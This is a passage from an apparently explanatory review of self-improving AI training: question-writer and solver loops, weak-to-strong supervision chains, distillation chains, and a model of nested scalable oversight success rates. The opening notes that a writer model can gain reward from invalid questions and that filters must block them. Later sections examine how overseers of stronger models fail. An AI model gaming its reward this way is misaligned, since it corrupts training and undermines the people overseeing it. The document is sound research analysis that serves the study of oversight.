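The bonus for validity is fairly small. The main part of the reward is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which peaks at 0.5 when agreement is 50%. Ignoring the skill bonus, an invalid question with 50% agreement earns 0.5, while a valid one with 80% agreement earns 0.4. The writer can therefore still gain from invalid questions, so the filter has to keep them out of the solver's training data.

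Xu and colleagues tested the checks by switching between writer and solver training every five steps. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Steps | Without checks | With checks | With checks and skill balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.2% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 50.4% | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| 40 | 50.4% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| 60 | 44.9% | 51.7% | 52.3% |

With switches only every 20 steps, the model without checks didn't collapse and still scored 50.0% at the end. Frequent switching lets the writer adapt to the solver sooner, which speeds up learning but apparently also the drift towards bad questions.

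Measured against a stronger model's judgements, the solver caught about 90% of the bad examples, even though it was judging answers that came from its own votes. About 70% of the examples it rejected were bad. If 500 of 1,000 examples were bad, the check would remove 450 of them and about 190 good ones. That would leave roughly 310 good examples and 50 bad ones, raising the share of good examples from 50% to 86%. The solver's accuracy as a judge didn't clearly decline during training, but the stronger model comes from the same Qwen family and could share some of the solver's mistakes.

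### Mixing in human-labelled examples

R-Few, a method by Yu, Liang and colleagues, uses human-labelled examples to keep the writer from drifting. The writer gets between zero and five of these examples each time it writes a question. When it gets none, it can explore freely, as in R-Zero. The solver trains on a mixture of self-written and human-labelled questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human-labelled ones.

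| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base, average of nine benchmarks | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few, 1% of the human-labelled set | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% of the set | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full set | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The full set has 232,000 questions, so 1% is about 2,300 and 5% is about 11,600. Even these small shares are a lot of questions for people to label in a specialised subject. With these examples, the variety and length of the self-written questions stayed stable.

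R-Few's advantage over R-Zero may come from using the examples to guide the writer, from training the solver on their correct answers, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the examples only to the writer in one run and only to the solver in another.

Documents can also supply trusted answers. In SPICE (2025), as Yu, Liang and colleagues describe it, the writer bases each question on a document and takes the answer from the text, so a hard question can have a correct label even if the solver's votes are wrong. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the writer-and-solver design to models that use a search engine, and rewards questions that are challenging and verifiable.

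### Rewarding the writer for the student's progress

SOAR also uses two copies of a model: a writer that produces practice problems and a student that trains on them. It rewards the writer based on whether the student gets better at a set of real hard problems, rather than on agreement. A problem that confuses the student therefore earns no reward unless training on it helps with the real problems.

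This reward measures what the developer wants more directly than agreement does, but it takes a lot of compute because the system has to train a student on a batch of questions before it can score the writer. Someone also has to supply correct answers to the real problems, although the student doesn't need worked solutions.

In SOAR, the student's progress depended more on whether the practice questions were well posed than on whether their solutions were correct. A clear question with a wrong answer can still be useful practice if the student has to use the right methods to attempt it. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar for images, where a model may compare or count objects correctly before reaching a wrong final answer.

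Wrong labels still matter in a system like R-Zero. SOAR's writer loses reward if a batch of questions fails to help the student on real problems, which limits the harm that wrong answers can do. R-Zero has no such limit because the solver's votes determine both the writer's reward and the solver's labels.

SOAR's finding also makes the falling accuracy figures in other systems harder to interpret. An ambiguous question has no single right answer, so its label will usually count as wrong. R-Zero's fall from 79% to 63% could therefore reflect more wrong answers to good questions, more bad questions, or both. RISE's figure of less than 10% explicitly combines the two.

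To separate them, researchers could have people sort model-written questions into three groups: well posed with a correct label, well posed with a wrong label, and badly posed. They could then train copies of the same solver on equal numbers of questions from each group, matched for agreement. If the second group improves the solver nearly as much as the first, developers should spend more effort checking questions than answers. If the second group makes the solver worse, label accuracy should continue to limit how quickly difficulty can rise.

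### Where the gains stop

Most of the improvement in these systems comes early. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in the first round and one point in the next two combined, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. DiagEvo's score rose for five rounds to 72.3%, then fell to 72.0% and 71.4% in the next two. With free question writing, the score peaked in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh.

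The peak can also come in a different round when another team runs the same method. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base improved in all three rounds of R-Zero. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with the official code, the score peaked at 51.9% after the first round and fell to 50.4% by the third. On Llama-3.1-8B, R-Zero ended at 27.1%, below the untrained model's 29.4%.

Other systems hadn't peaked when their training ended. D2Evo was still improving after three rounds on all three models tested. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images without external data, reports that average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, when it reached 56.6%. These runs may have stopped too early to show a decline. The number of rounds is also a poor basis for comparison, since a solver gets 15 training steps per round in R-Zero and five per cycle in RISE.

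A developer therefore needs a way to detect the peak. Wei and colleagues used 600 held-out labelled questions, and the score on these was highest in round 5 in all three of their main runs with Qwen3-8B-Base. A set of this size is enough to detect a large collapse, but its scores have a standard error of nearly two points, so a decline as small as DiagEvo's 0.9 points over two rounds would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single run.

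## How large a gap in ability each supervisor can bridge

The schedules described so far make the problems harder from round to round. A developer can also increase the ability of the models in steps, by building a chain in which each model supervises one that is only somewhat stronger, instead of having a weak model supervise a much stronger one. The ability gap between a supervisor and the model it trains or oversees is then a second kind of step size.

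### How an ability gap differs from a gap between problems

The accuracy of a label depends on the supervisor's ability and the problem's difficulty, but not on the student's ability. The student's ability affects how it responds to wrong labels. A stronger student may be able to learn the task despite them, but if it copies them, its performance falls further below what it could achieve.

In the addition experiments, the model labelled its own sums, so only the problems got harder. In a chain of models that all work on the same kind of problem, only the models' ability changes. Difficulty and ability rise together when developers build a stronger model to do harder work. The ability gap then widens, and the supervisor's labels also get worse because the problems are harder.

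### The 2023 chess experiment

The best-known evidence for chains comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The task was to find the best move in a chess puzzle. A small model trained on correct moves labelled 50,000 new puzzles, and a larger model trained on those labels. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

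(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students could recover more than 40% of the performance gap when it was small, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, recovery also fell as the student got larger. Burns and colleagues therefore added two models of intermediate size, with each model labelling a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the next. This worked better than supervising the student directly, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off.

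Chains helped much less on other tasks. In preliminary experiments, they slightly improved language classification and did not improve predictions of which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues warned that chains alone would not be enough to align models much more capable than their supervisors.

They point out that recovery on these other tasks didn't fall as the gap widened. An invented example shows why that matters. A supervisor scores 60%, and the next three sizes would reach 70%, 80% and 90% with correct labels:

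| Recovered in one jump | Recovered in each small step | Accuracy after one jump | Accuracy after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 63% | 78% |
| 50% | 20% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 63% | 66% |

The first row resembles chess. The second resembles the language tasks, where larger students recovered more of the gap. In the third, recovery is always 10%, about what Burns and colleagues found for chatbot preferences. The chain should still gain a little there, because its last supervisor is better than its first. They saw no gain, but it may have been too small to notice. Alternatively, an intermediate model's labels may be less useful than its accuracy suggests, because it learned from another model's labels, while the recovery figures come from supervisors that learned from correct ones.

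Part of the chess result may also come from avoiding the damage that training with a very weak supervisor can do. Some students with such supervisors did worse than the same model without puzzle training. The recovery measure doesn't show this because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with its starting point.

In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles labeled with correct moves, which removed the label errors but kept the gap in difficulty. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse. So correct labels don't guarantee progress across a wide gap in difficulty, and a better chain of supervisors wouldn't fix this problem.

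### Chains with one intermediate model

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue that weak supervision has worked only if the student ends up better than it was before. In one of their tests, small models answered questions in the style of a pirate, often with factual mistakes. GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on those answers and then supplied answers for GPT-4o-mini, which was meant to learn the style without the mistakes.

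They compared this chain with a method in which the strong model sees a few of the weak answers as examples, writes new answers itself and trains on those. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10. These are averages over four weak models:

| Method | Content, TruthfulQA | Style, TruthfulQA | Content, AlpacaEval | Style, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
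| Strong model writes new answers | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that the chain partly protected the strong model's accuracy but still corrupted the model too much. Having the strong model write the answers transferred just as much of the style with far less damage on TruthfulQA, but transferred less of the style on AlpacaEval.

Chains have since become a standard comparison method, though their details vary. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses chains such as Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The intermediate model in these chains relabels the data it has just trained on, while the chess chain used new puzzles at each step. Relabelling old data is riskier if the model has memorised its supervisor's errors, as the addition model did with its own.

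### The 2026 distillation chains

The most thorough test of chains so far found no benefit. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, studied a method in which the teacher never writes an answer for the student to copy:

1. The student writes its own solution to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the solution and computes how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) at that point.
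3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave it a lower one.

They used Qwen2.5 models on grade-school and competition mathematics. Only the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, went through reinforcement learning with correct answers. This "expert" then either taught a larger student directly or started a chain, in which the best version of each student taught the next size up. Some chains used every size and others skipped some. A variant of the method rewards tokens that the teacher's own training made more likely. The table gives the highest accuracy that each student reached:

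| Student | Direct | Chain | Direct, variant | Chain, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0% to 71.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Every chain peaked below direct transfer, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones.

The differences are small, however. The test set has about 6,300 questions, so each score has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6 points. Bao, Li and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. The results all point the same way, but they aren't independent, because a chain's later students depend on its earlier ones. The results are good evidence that the intermediate models didn't help and weaker evidence that they did harm.

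### Why a teacher with a higher score can teach less

The intermediate models had much higher scores than the first teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the chain scored 53.0%, compared with the expert's 39.8%, yet the 3-billion-parameter student learned slightly less from it. The results for the 7-billion-parameter student show the same thing with more teachers. The gains in the second column are approximate, calculated from the reported scores:

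| Teacher | Teacher's gain from training | Teacher's score | Student's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, trained on correct answers | 23 points | 39.8% | 72.7% |
| 1.5 billion, trained on correct answers | 25 points | 63.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 billion, early in the same training | 13 points | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| 3 billion, at the end of that training | 20 points | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| 1.5 or 3 billion, from a chain | 14 or 7 points | 53.0% or 60.4% | 70.0% to 71.3% |

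A teacher's score reflects both what it learned in pretraining and what it later learned from correct answers. A larger student from the same family probably learned the same things better in its own pretraining, so it can gain from the teacher only what the teacher learned from correct answers. The 14-billion-parameter student, for example, scored about 73% before the expert taught it, far above the expert's own score. The early 3-billion-parameter teacher scored high mainly because it was a larger model, and it taught less than the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which had learned more from correct answers.

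Bao, Li and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

student's error ≈ 0.97 × *S*^(−0.30) × *T*^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

*S* and *T* are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, with *T* capped at *S*. At the same score, a larger teacher is therefore worse. A 3-billion-parameter teacher has to score about 64% to teach as well as the 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but the one in the full chain scored only 60.4%. The formula was fitted partly to the chains, so this describes their failure without confirming the explanation. The result from the early 3-billion-parameter teacher wasn't used in the fit, so it does test the formula. The formula predicted that this teacher's student would score 74.1%, and it scored 73.8%.

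The table also shows that a narrower gap does help when the teacher has itself trained on correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter student gained nearly five points from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained this way. In the chains, only the first model trained on correct answers, so each student could learn only what the model before it had kept. Bao, Li and colleagues suggest that some of what the expert learned is lost at every stage.

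### Why chess and mathematics gave opposite results

The most likely reason is that the chess students copied their supervisor's moves, while the mathematics students wrote their own solutions. Bao, Li and colleagues also tested copying, though not in chains. One pass of training on the smallest expert's solutions lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from about 73% to nearly the expert's own 40%. Students that only copied did worse in every pair of models than students that wrote their own solutions, by 28.4 points for the widest gap and by less than one point when teacher and student were the same size.

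If copying gets that much worse as the gap widens, smaller steps could improve results a lot. They had less to improve in on-policy distillation. With the smallest expert as teacher, students with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters got 58%, 39%, 58% and 35% of the gain they got from a teacher of their own size. The 1.5-billion-parameter student was nearest in size to the expert but got no larger share than the 7-billion-parameter one.

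A chain of mathematics models that copy would test this explanation. If it beats direct copying while the other kind of chain still fails, the training method accounts for the reversal. If it fails too, the cause must lie elsewhere, and there are several candidates:

- The chess models covered a far wider range. The largest Qwen model had only 28 times as many parameters as the smallest.
- The chess chain used new puzzles at every step, while the mathematics chain used the same problems throughout.
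- The chess students trained for a fixed time. The mathematics scores come from the best point in each run, which hides the decline that often followed when the teacher was very weak. Direct transfer may therefore look safer than it would to a developer who couldn't tell when to stop.

Neither experiment supports using a chain when a checker is available for the student's own problems, because training the student directly with reinforcement learning beat every method that relied on a weaker teacher.

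### The best number of oversight steps

A chain can also oversee models rather than train them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a process in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one.

They treat each step as a contest that the overseer either wins or loses. Ratings work as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A contest can favour one side even when both models have the same general ability. If it favours the overseer by *h* points, the total ability gap is *G* and both sides improve equally with ability, then a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

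[1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *h*)/400))]^*n*

The expression in square brackets is the overseer's chance of winning one contest. It is raised to the power *n* because the overseer has to win all *n* contests. Adding steps makes each contest easier but creates more chances to fail, much as extra rounds can add errors when only the problems get harder.

In an invented example, the gap is 800 points and the contest favours the overseer by 400. The overseer then wins each contest with probability 1/(1 + 10^((gap − 400)/400)):

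| Steps | Gap in each step | Success of each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 88% | 13% |

Four steps are best. Using more steps makes each gap smaller, but this stops helping because the overseer wins only 91% of contests even against a model of equal ability. Once the steps are small, the other 9% causes most of the failures, and every extra step adds that risk again.

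The overseer's built-in advantage matters more than the number of steps. If that advantage were 800 points instead of 400, four-step oversight would succeed 88% of the time. With no advantage, one-step oversight would succeed 1% of the time and four-step oversight 0.3%.

Engels and colleagues found the same pattern more generally by computing the success rate for 1 to 20 steps:

- When the contest favours the overseer, a larger ability gap calls for more steps. In some cases, extra steps raise the chance of success from about 5% to 95%.
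- When the contest is very easy for the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap.
- When the contest favours the stronger model, a single step appears best. They proved this for contests that favour neither side and for those that are extremely hard for the overseer.

The same study also measured how ability affected results in four kinds of contest between language models. In three of them, overseers' performance rose faster with ability than their opponents' did, and the best number of supervision steps kept rising as the ability gap widened. In the fourth, opponents' performance rose faster, and two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, while one step was best for larger gaps.

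Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates for a gap of 400 points were only 9.4%, 10.0%, 13.5% and 51.7%. The highest rate is close to chance, because an overseer could win half of those contests by guessing. All four rates are extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the success rates assumes that winning one contest doesn't change the chance of winning the next. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they note that dependence between steps could reduce or worsen errors.

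If the same weakness causes all the failures, the product underestimates how often the whole chain succeeds. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time in half of all chains and 57% in the other half. The average is still 76%, as in the four-step example, but the whole chain succeeds 46% of the time instead of 33% because the failures are concentrated in the same chains. In the extreme case where all steps succeed or fail together, a four-step chain succeeds 76% of the time and an eight-step chain 85%, so adding steps never lowers the chain's success rate.

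Dependence between steps can also make the product of the measured rates too high. The product is exact if each rate is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. But an overseer produced by earlier steps may be worse at its job than the ready-made models in the experiments, in which case the true rates are lower than the measured ones.

### Whether a successful step yields a trustworthy supervisor

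The calculation also assumes that once a model passes its contest, it can use all its ability to oversee the next model. But an overseer can win a contest without finding every flaw in its opponent. The distillation chains show a related problem in training, where each new teacher scored higher than the first but taught no better.

Small losses of this kind lower the best number of steps, so a developer who ignored them would choose too many. Suppose in the 800-point example each successful step leaves the next overseer 50 points weaker than it should be, and the losses add up. Three steps are then best, with a 23% chance of success. Four steps succeed 20% of the time, and eight steps succeed only 3% of the time, compared with 27% without the losses.

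In another respect, the model is too strict for training chains, because it counts one lost contest as the failure of the whole chain. That makes sense if losing means that an untrustworthy model becomes the supervisor. In training, however, a wrong label does limited damage, and students often become more accurate than the model that labelled their data. The best number of steps for oversight may therefore be wrong for training, even with the same models.

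Engels and colleagues suggest that their framework could also cover training on weak labels, but leave this to future work. Such a study would need to compare supervisors produced by a chain with ready-made models of the same ability. The difference would show how much each step loses. The current estimates are based on the assumption that this loss is zero.
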